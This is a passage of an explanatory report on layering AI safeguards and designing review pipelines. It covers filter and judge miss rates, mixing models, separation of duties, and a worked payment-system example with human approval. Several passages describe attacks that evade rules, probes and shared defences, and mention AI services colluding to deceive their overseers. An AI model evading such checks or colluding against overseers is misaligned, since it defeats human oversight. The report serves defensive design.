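Here g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. For the pair in the earlier example, where each one misses 5% and both miss the same 4%, the result would be equivalent to 1.07 layers.

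Using judges from different companies made little difference. An OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge were together worth 1.38 layers, or 1.26 if a referral counts as a miss. Pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.21 to 1.32 by either count. The rules helped more because they don't rely on a language model to interpret the text.

A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few actions that panels had missed, even though it missed 86% of the actions by itself.

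Nobody tried to evade the filters in Yang's experiment, but someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53% of the actions in one set about cloud systems, a subject they were not designed for. On another team's data, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

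Changing what a filter reads can help even when the filter is a model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a filter that reads the conversation with a probe on internal activations, and this pair stopped more attacks than two filters that both read the conversation. All had the same training data, so the benefit came from the probe's different source of information. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe failed completely once the search had adapted to it, so relying too heavily on this approach is risky.

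*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that defences hardened toward similar goals can be left with the same weaknesses, so an attack developed on one works on the others.

Permission limits don't depend on recognising an attack. If an assistant can read a calendar but can't send messages, a successful attack can't make it email the calendar to a stranger. Yang mentions two such designs. CaMeL checks what a program may do before each tool call, and Progent grants privileges for particular tools and arguments. But Yang found no measurements of how often such limits fail together with other layers.

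Safeguards need to be tested together because they change one another's inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that 47% of harmful requests would get past all six safeguards other than the strong filter. When they attacked the assembled system, 57.3% did. The best of the six let through 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about seven percentage points.

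### False alarms and upkeep

Each filter can also block harmless requests. If two filters each block 2% of harmless requests, together they block between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Filters that make different mistakes therefore let fewer attacks through but usually cause more false alarms.

False alarms add up quickly because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but blocks 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 950 harmful ones and blocks 19,980 harmless ones, or about 21 false alarms for every harmful request caught.

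Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards led to far more refusals of harmless requests. Vicuna by itself refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The assembled system also answered only two of 400 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious.

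A filter that stops more attacks may also refuse more harmless requests. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), GPT-5 stopped 62.5% of attacks as a filter and wrongly refused 5.9% of harmless requests, while GPT-4o stopped 53.6% and wrongly refused 3.7%. The fixed-rule checks in *ChannelGuard* (2026) took about five milliseconds each and raised false alarms in at most 3.3% of clean cases, but an attack adapted to them still got through. A check that fails safe can also keep a system from finishing its task. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), a rule-based guard for a self-driving system uses radar to detect obstacles the camera network doesn't recognise. It reduced serious collisions by up to 53%, but the car more often stopped and ran out of time.

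Filters also need maintenance. In Yang's study, the developers added rules as test cases exposed gaps. Thresholds need adjusting too. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their probe to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their benchmark.

If the filter runs on a provider's model, its behaviour can change without any action by the developer. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the earlier Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Opus 4.8 answered nearly half of the batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, and in most of these the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. A developer who doesn't log that name may be relying on test results from a different model than the one now running the filter.

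## Mixing several models compared with repeating the best one

A developer who makes several calls per question can send them to different models or send them all to the strongest one. Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) asks several models and has another model combine their answers. Self-MoA also combines several answers, but they all come from one model.

### The two algorithms

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges models in layers. In the first layer, each model, called a proposer, answers the question alone. Each model in the next layer receives the question, all of those answers, an instruction to write one better response, and a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong. Further layers repeat this step, and in the last layer a single model, the aggregator, writes the final answer. The main version used six open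 models and three layers, so each question took 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Wenzhe Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) changes only which models propose answers. Its method, Self-MoA, samples the strongest model six times and gives the answers to the aggregator with the instruction unchanged.

Both teams used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares each response with one written by GPT-4. The models are now old, so the win rates, adjusted for length, matter only as history:

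| System | Win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM alone, the strongest of the six | 53.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Six models, two layers | 59.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Six models, three layers | 65.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| WizardLM six times, two layers | 65.7% | Li and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite result. Six different proposers scored 61.3%, while six samples from one model scored 56.7%. They did not name the repeated model, but another of their tables gives the same score for Qwen1.5-110B as the only proposer. That table gives 63.8% for WizardLM, so repeating the best model apparently beat the mixture in the original experiments too.

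### Quality against diversity

Li and colleagues then tried three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and maths. Repeating the best model for each subject beat all 13 mixtures they tested, by 3.8 points on code but by less than a point on the other two. Choosing the best model this way requires knowing the subject in advance. When they repeated the same model on all three subjects and averaged the scores, the best mixture won by 0.35 points.

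They also fitted a simple equation to about 70 groups of proposers per benchmark:

performance = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

Quality is the proposers' average accuracy, and diversity is an estimate of how many distinct answers they gave. An increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in diversity. Quality helped more in this pool, where the proposers differed widely in ability, but there would be little quality to gain among equally good models.

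A smaller test is consistent with this. Adding a different model of about the same accuracy to 30 combined samples from Qwen2-7B raised the score by around two points, while adding one that was five points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

### When a weaker forecaster earns its place

For averaged predictions, we can work out exactly how much weaker a new member can be. Suppose several models forecast the probability of an event. Let pᵢ be one model's forecast, p̄ the average forecast, and y the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Then:

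pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the models. The cross term vanishes because the differences from the average sum to zero. Rearranging gives:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) show that a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement. They call this disagreement "ambiguity" and point out that it can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

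For example, suppose two models assign probabilities of 90% and 50% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The variance between their forecasts is 0.04, so the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. This is lower than the models' average error but higher than the better model's error.

Now let A be the stronger model and B the weaker, with squared errors a and b averaged over many questions. Let D be the average squared difference between their forecasts, and d the same quantity for two separate forecasts by A. Averaging A with B gives an error of (a + b)/2 − D/4, and averaging two forecasts by A gives a − d/4. B is therefore a better second member than another forecast by A if:

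b − a < (D − d)/2

With a = 0.16, D = 0.08 and d = 0.02, B can be worse than A by up to 0.03:

| B's error | A and B averaged | A averaged with itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.155 |

In the second row, giving B a quarter of the weight instead of half would lower the pair's error to 0.155, the same as repeating A. A weaker model can therefore be worth including at a lower weight.

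Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. The best team had two forecasts from a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

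The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose the team of models using the same 113 questions they scored it on, and gave no confidence intervals. They also allowed at most three forecasts per model, so they never tested five forecasts from the best model.

### Votes and combined answers

The identity applies to the average of the models' votes, but a majority vote rounds that average to yes or no. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and split two to one. Their disagreement is 2/9 whichever side is right, but it helps if the two are right and does harm if they are wrong. If they are right, the average vote has a squared error of 1/9, and rounding reduces it to 0. If they are wrong, the squared error is 4/9, and rounding raises it to 1.

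Weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. If one model is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and all three are independent, their majority is right only 79% of the time. The two weaker models would each have to be right 75% of the time for the majority to match the strong model alone, and correlated errors would change that threshold.

In MoA, the aggregator writes a new answer, so there is no average at all. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the dispute between MoA and Self-MoA depends on this step. They describe a selector that picks one answer by its quality s, which is 0 for a random choice and 1 for always finding the best answer. If a team's answers have average quality M and the best answer in each set has average quality O, selection yields sO + (1 − s)M. The team beats a single model of average quality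 μ when:

s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

If the best model averages 80 points, the team averages 74 and the best answer in each set averages 90, the selector needs s above 6/16, or 0.375.

In an experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues with 42 tasks, judges picked one answer from a mixed team of models, and it had a win rate of 81% against a single answer by Claude Opus. Picking from three Opus answers gave 51%, and blending the mixed team's answers gave 18%. But some judges had helped to select the answers they later assessed. When the researchers used entirely separate judges, the order of the results stayed the same but the effects shrank by 53–67%.

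Wang and colleagues found that blending answers beat picking one, so blending isn't always worse. A larger experiment also casts doubt on the formula's assumption that repeated answers leave nothing to choose from.

### Comparisons with recent models

Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, took five answers from each of 23 models on three sets of hard science questions. They chose pools of models in eight ways, including by accuracy, by size and by how much the models' errors differed. They then combined the models in each pool using a router (which picks a model before it answers), a majority vote or a judge.

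Larger pools nearly always did worse, and most fell below their best member using the same method. With voting or judging, the budget even favoured the mixtures, since three models supplied 15 answers and the best model alone supplied five. On the largest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, repeating the best model helped considerably:

| Method, best single model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 29.4% |
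| Majority of five answers | 32.2% |
| Judge picks one of five answers | 36.5% |

The main exceptions were pools from a single family, especially Gemma 4. Pools chosen for accuracy gained up to two points with a judge on one of the smaller benchmarks. Marjanović and colleagues combined answers using simple methods, and acknowledge that better ones might handle more variety.

They also found that models described as specialised may not differ in useful ways. Llama-3.1-8B did better on physics and chemistry than versions that other developers had trained specifically for those subjects.

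Chen compared mixing several models with repeating the best one, using equal budgets and models of only loosely similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%). Three answers from different models beat three from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, and the mixture did better in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. The correlation between errors was 0.42 in the mixture and 0.80 in repeated samples. On a set of maths problems, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

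Some results that favour mixing models use a baseline that is easier to beat than the best single model. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two different agents can match 16 identical ones. However, the models it tested were small and old, and one of its main comparisons is between a mixture and the average of its members, not the best member.

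Mixing models can beat repeating the best one by a few points when the models are about equally good, but it usually does worse when someone adds models without checking that they are. This fits with Liu's maths tests, where cross-model consensus did well in some cases, and with Kohli's panel, which barely beat its best judge.

### What several models cost to run

Both designs multiply the number of calls, but a mixture can still be cheap. In 2024, a two-layer version of MoA scored about four points higher than GPT-4 Turbo. It cost less than half as much because its members were inexpensive open models. Replacing only some proposers with smaller ones is less promising, since *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that proposers of the same size generally worked better than a mix of sizes.

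A mixture's calls can run in parallel, but *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out that the aggregator has to wait for the slowest model. With MoA, the user also sees nothing until the last layer begins to write. Patel and colleagues report 47% more delay for their voting system, even though it runs its calls in parallel.

Differences in format can look like differences in ability. Chen's first grading program looked for the first letter of an answer and often misread models that wrote at length. It scored Llama-4-Maverick 26 percentage points too low. Chen could regrade the stored answers, but in a live vote the same fault would discard good votes without anyone noticing. The developer has to test the answer-reading program with every model's output, and again after each update.

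Each extra provider also brings another set of access keys, another contract and another company that receives the users' data. If each of three providers had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 3%. The amount of testing also grows faster than the number of models. A system that must keep working as long as at least one of its three models is available has seven possible line-ups, and a prompt that works in one line-up may fail in another.

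### What they offer besides accuracy

A second provider can keep a system running during an outage, but only if the system can do without the first. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Three providers, all required | 131 hours |
| Two providers, either sufficient | 13 minutes |

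*Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026) presents a system in which three models each propose an answer and score one another's answers. If a model fails, the system retries it, and if it fails again, the system continues without it.

A pipeline that mixes models may still depend on a single provider. Wang and colleagues ran all six of their open models through one company's service, so an outage there could have stopped them all. A developer can guard against outages without mixing models in ordinary use, either by running one open model with two hosting companies or by keeping a tested substitute ready.

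Disagreement can also show which answers need human review. Pecerskis and Smirnovs measure how evenly the models' scores are spread across the candidate answers. They propose stopping the discussion when agreement is high and passing the question to stronger models or a person when it stays low. They tested the rules for stopping and for calling stronger models on recorded discussions, not in live use.

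A second model can sometimes reveal an error that the first model makes every time, which repeated samples from the first model cannot do. The developer can keep the stronger model's answer and use the other model only to decide what a person should check, so the weaker model cannot outvote the stronger one.

### The case for one model throughout

Repeating a good model brings much of the benefit people hope to get from a team of different models. In *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026), gpt-oss-120b averaged 74.2% on nine benchmarks with a single call, 76.3% with self-consistency and 77.7% when it filled every role in Mixture-of-Agents (MoA). On medical diagnosis, MoA raised its score from 56.4% to 71.9%.

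Mixing models can improve accuracy, but the gain is harder to achieve. On 330 maths problems, the best of Chen's 67 models was right 83.6% of the time, and at least one model was right 94.8% of the time. A router, which picks a model for each question, would therefore add 11.2 points if it always chose perfectly. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen trained a router that scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for always using the best model. Three more sophisticated routers did no better. One of these was GPT-5-mini, which was given a description of every model's strengths and picked the best overall model for every question.

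A developer who uses one model maintains one set of prompts, parses one output format and follows one update schedule. The time saved can go into tests, search tools or labelled examples, which may improve results by more than the two or three points that a well-matched mixture gained in Chen's experiment. But the developer first has to find the best model, and repeat the comparison when new models appear.

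The case for repeating the best model is strongest for producing answers. In review, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots, and the results depend on which model reviews which. A developer can still use the best model repeatedly to write the answer and have a different model check it.

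## Separation of duties and independent review in pipeline design

A developer who gives the review to a different model still has to decide what each role may see and change, and who can overrule it. Accountants, banks and engineers faced similar decisions long before language models. Their usual rule is that whoever makes a change should not be the only one to approve it. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details can't also release payments to that supplier.

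Separation of duties reduces the risks of abuse and undetected error, but in different ways. A clerk who wants to pay a friend needs an accomplice, so the approver only has to be honest and able to refuse. An honest mistake is harder to stop because the approver has to notice something the clerk missed. If both learned the same wrong rule for converting currencies, the approver won't catch the clerk's mistake.

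Separate permissions can limit the damage if an attacker hides instructions in a document that the worker reads. If the worker and critic would both make the same mistake, catching it takes different knowledge or an external check.

### What four standards require

The writers of the following standards had people, organisations or control systems in mind, so applying them to prompts takes some interpretation.

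*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US standards agency NIST, includes a control on separation of duties, AC-5. AC-5 requires organisations to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access permissions to match. For instance, the staff who manage access should not also manage the audit. The explanation of AC-5 covers abuse of privileges and collusion but not honest error.

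Two prompts that run under one account would not satisfy AC-5, because an instruction such as "do not approve your own work" is not an access permission. Two accounts could satisfy it even if the same model uses both, since NIST allows separation between "different individuals or roles" and lets the organisation choose which duties to separate. The next control, AC-6, limits both people and software processes to the access their tasks require. But a developer who can edit both prompts and both sets of permissions still holds both duties.

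US bank regulators pay more attention to error. In banking, a "model" is a quantitative method, such as one for estimating whether a borrower will repay. In their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called for "effective challenge" of such models. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence, and the incentives are stronger when the reviewers are separate from the developers.

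The regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), effective challenge still requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Under both versions, banks should also consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, which is the banking equivalent of a common-mode failure.

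Prompting the same model again as a critic could meet part of this requirement. The developer can give the critic influence by requiring its approval before the pipeline continues, and can measure its competence. Objectivity is harder to achieve because many models readily accept their own errors. The 2026 guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of such systems.

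The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, a technology it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework suggests stronger controls, including more independent validation, where a failure would have worse consequences. By that measure, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. But the framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

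IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems, divides independence into three parts:

- **Technical:** the reviewers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools.
- **Managerial:** a separate organisation runs the review, chooses what to examine, and reports its findings without interference.
- **Financial:** the developers don't control the review's budget.

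Using one model with separate prompts for the worker and the reviewer fails the technical requirement, because the model that produced the work also reviews it. A fresh context and a copy of the original request would at least let the reviewer assess the problem for itself. The other two requirements have rough counterparts in a pipeline. A worker that chooses which files the reviewer reads partly manages its own review. If the two share a token budget, a worker that has trouble with the code can leave too few tokens for the review.

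IEEE 1012 lets reviewers share some tools with developers, such as compilers, if the reviewers test the tools for faults that could hide errors in the system. A pipeline developer could similarly test a shared model by measuring how often it overlooks its own mistakes.

The strictest of the four rules comes from nuclear power. In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy on computerised reactor protection systems, in which one software fault could disable every copy at once. If such a fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection and a documented reason to believe the same fault is unlikely to disable that as well. The backup can be lower grade than the main system if its quality is sufficient. Operators also need displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers. The Commission has since given applicants more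 room to justify other measures with risk analysis.

This policy puts the burden of proof on the designer. Two prompts to one model would not satisfy it, because an error in the weights can affect the responses to both. Using a model from another company would not automatically satisfy it either, because models from different companies often fail together, as Kohli found.

### Separate services on a common base

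In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that highly capable AI could be a collection of services with limited tasks rather than a single agent, with some services checking others. One service might propose a design while others test it and look for flaws, leaving people to choose. The services might collude to deceive people, but Drexler argued that developers can make this difficult by using many systems with different knowledge and tasks, and by limiting what they remember and communicate.

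Foundation models weaken this argument because prompting one model many times is cheaper than developing many separate systems. Restricting communication between the services also does not remove errors or unwanted tendencies that they share from the start.

Part of Drexler's argument still holds. A service that can only propose changes can't release a payment, whatever model it runs on. Developers can also choose different models, but they have to do so deliberately.

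In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call correlated failure among agents that share a base model "monoculture collapse". They wrote the analysis at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for companies that control all the agents they use. They describe a shared base model as the usual arrangement, since differentiating the agents takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation. They distinguish monoculture, which is present as soon as someone specifies the system, from conformity, in which agents influence one another.

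In one hypothetical example, a company detects fraud with five agents that monitor transactions, analyse patterns, score risk, check compliance and generate alerts. All five are fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a wording that this model consistently misclassifies, so every agent misses the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because the agents all agree. The fraud continues until human auditors notice it.

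To look for such a weakness in advance, Reid and colleagues suggest giving all the agents the same legitimate transactions and new kinds of fraud, then measuring how similar their responses are. Similarity alone is a poor measure of the weakness, because the agents agree just as closely when they all catch a fraud as when they all miss it. It is more useful to measure how often they miss the same fraud, which requires test cases with known answers.

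### A pipeline that changes a payment system

Suppose a company wants its payment system to retry failed transfers automatically. The main danger is paying twice, because the bank may have completed a transfer even though its reply never arrived.

In the following design, model A is the one that writes this kind of code best in the company's own tests. Model B comes from another family and has proved good at catching A's errors.

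| Role | Filled by | May see | May do | External check | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Model A | Request, code, documentation | Write a plan | None | Whether the plan covers the request |
| Worker | Model A | Request, plan, code, ordinary tests | Edit a copy of the code and run it on invented payments | Compiler and ordinary tests | What to do if it gets stuck |
| Test writer | Model B | Request and a description of the system's inputs and outputs | Write tests that the worker can't see | Whether the tests catch deliberately broken code | Whether the expected results are right |
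| Critic | Model B, new session | Request, plan, changed code, test results | Run the code and object, but not edit | A test that demonstrates the fault, where possible | Disputes between critic and worker |
| Judge | Ordinary program | Test results, objections, approvals | Block the change or pass it on | Fixed rules decide the verdict | Any exception to the rules |
| Releaser | Ordinary program with the only key to the live system | The approved version | Install or remove that version | Comparison with the bank's records | Whether to release, and when to expand |

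A person reads the plan because every later role relies on it. The worker and critic also receive the original request, so they may notice if the plan leaves something out, as the shared specifications did in the earlier examples.

The critic can't edit the code, partly because reviewers sometimes break working programs, as Codex did when it reviewed Claude's code. A critic that rewrites the code also becomes its author, so another reviewer has to check the new version.

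The judge doesn't need a language model. It passes a change only if all the tests succeed, no objection remains open and the right people have approved. The releaser compares the code's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version, so nobody can alter the code between approval and release.

For a payment system, a person should approve each release before it goes out. The new version can then handle 1% of transfers while a person monitors it and can intervene. Morrison Foerster calls the first arrangement human-in-the-loop and the second human-on-the-loop. A change to the wording of a receipt could go through with much less supervision.

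The engineer who maintains the prompts should not be the only person who approves a release, and neither that engineer nor the models should be able to edit the log. Otherwise the people who run the pipeline could bypass the separation it enforces between the models.

By Song's classification, the critic is independent in context, time, structure and model. However, the critic and the test writer both run on model B, so the critic may overlook a case that the test writer left out. The company could use a third model for the tests, or have a person write the most important ones.

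Suppose model A writes code that gives every attempt at a transfer a new reference number. If the code retries a transfer that already went through, the bank treats the retry as a separate payment and pays twice. The ordinary tests don't reveal this because their simulated bank always replies. If model A also filled the critic's role, it might accept the new reference numbers for the same reason it wrote them. A test in which the simulated bank makes the transfer but doesn't reply would reveal the duplicate payment.

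### What an external check can't decide

A test can run without a language model, but a person or model still has to choose the test and the expected result. If model B made the same mistake and wrote a test that requires a new reference number for every attempt, the faulty code would pass. A person should therefore confirm the expected results. Similarly, a database lookup can confirm that an account number matches the supplier's record, but not that the record is correct.

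A proof checker can rule out errors in reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented an AI-generated proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version for the proof checker Lean was ready a day after the proof. Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so readers don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

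However, Lean can't verify that the formal statement expresses what people meant by the conjecture. Someone has to compare the two and check the definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

In the payment system, a developer might use Lean to prove that a retry never changes the total amount of money in all accounts. Code that pays twice or pays the wrong person would still satisfy this statement, because the sender loses exactly what the recipient gains.

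A better statement is that each request sends its amount to the named recipient at most once. Code that never pays anyone would also satisfy this, so the developer also has to state when a payment must occur. The proof would still depend on the bank ignoring repeated reference numbers, which only the bank's documentation or a test with the bank can confirm. If one model writes both the code and the formal statement, the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

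### Measuring the critic's misses

The company also needs to know how often the critic accepts this particular worker's errors. Planting errors is a quick way to test a critic, but a model's own errors can be harder to catch, as Tsui found. A better test uses the worker's real drafts, saved before review, and judges each one independently of the critic, for example with hidden tests or an expert's assessment.

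An expert audit of the critic has to include drafts that the critic accepted, because those contain the errors it missed. Suppose the critic reviews 1,000 drafts, accepts 900 and rejects 100. Experts examine all the rejected drafts and find that 60 are wrong. They also examine a random sample of 90 accepted drafts and find that three are wrong, which suggests that about 30 of the 900 are wrong.

The critic therefore missed about 30 of 90 wrong drafts (33%) and rejected 40 of about 910 correct ones (4%). A developer who forgot to scale up the sample would count three misses among 63 wrong drafts and calculate a miss rate of 5%.

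The estimate of 33% is still very uncertain because it depends on only three misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 59%, so the experts would need to examine more of the accepted drafts before the company relied on the estimate.

A rejection should count as a catch only if the critic identified the real fault, because a worker given the wrong reason may change something harmless and resubmit the same error. Running model A as a critic on the same drafts would show whether model B is worth the extra trouble. The company should repeat the measurement whenever either model or its prompt changes.

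### Choosing which cases to check

Experts can't examine every change, so sending them the ones reviewers disagreed on seems natural. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* calculates when this is a good idea, using simulated votes instead of votes from real models.

Nine reviewers each vote yes or no. In 90% of cases, each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the remaining 10%, a shared failure such as misleading evidence raises each reviewer's error rate to 80% in one version of the calculation and 90% in another. The study's formula gives these chances that the majority is wrong:

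| Vote | 80% error in a shared failure | 90% error in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the 80% version, the closest votes are the most likely to be wrong. In the 90% version, a unanimous vote is more likely to be wrong than a five-to-four vote, because a strong shared failure tends to lead all nine reviewers to the same wrong answer.

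The study then compared ways of choosing about a quarter of the cases for a verifier that is wrong only 2% of the time. The table shows the share of final verdicts that were wrong:

| Cases checked | 80% error in a shared failure | 90% error in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Cases with the largest expected benefit | 7.93% | 6.73% |

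In the 90% version, checking the closest votes does worse than checking at random. The best rule is to check all the unanimous votes first and then the five-to-four votes.

These gains depend on a verifier that does not share the failure. If the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case in the 80% version raises the error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%. A verifier that uses the same model as the reviewers, or reads the same misleading evidence, could come close to this worst case.

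A company usually doesn't know in advance how strongly its reviewers' failures are correlated. It can find out by having experts check random cases at every level of reviewer agreement, including unanimous approvals, and then moving more checks to the levels with the most errors. The experts' checks of accepted drafts can also help estimate the critic's miss rate.

This requires keeping the original vote counts. Suppose nine reviewers work in three groups of three, and a change is supported by two reviewers in the first group, two in the second and none in the third. If each group reports only its majority, the change appears to win by two groups to one, although only four of the nine reviewers support it.

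### Audits of model developers

The company can test how a model behaves in its pipeline, but it can't see how the developer trained it. The Federal Reserve acknowledges a similar problem with the bank models it covers, because vendors may not share the underlying code, data or methods.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The audits start in 2028. The law does not govern how those developers' customers assign roles in a pipeline. A company could still use one audited model as planner, worker, critic and judge, and the audit would not make the critic any more independent of the worker.
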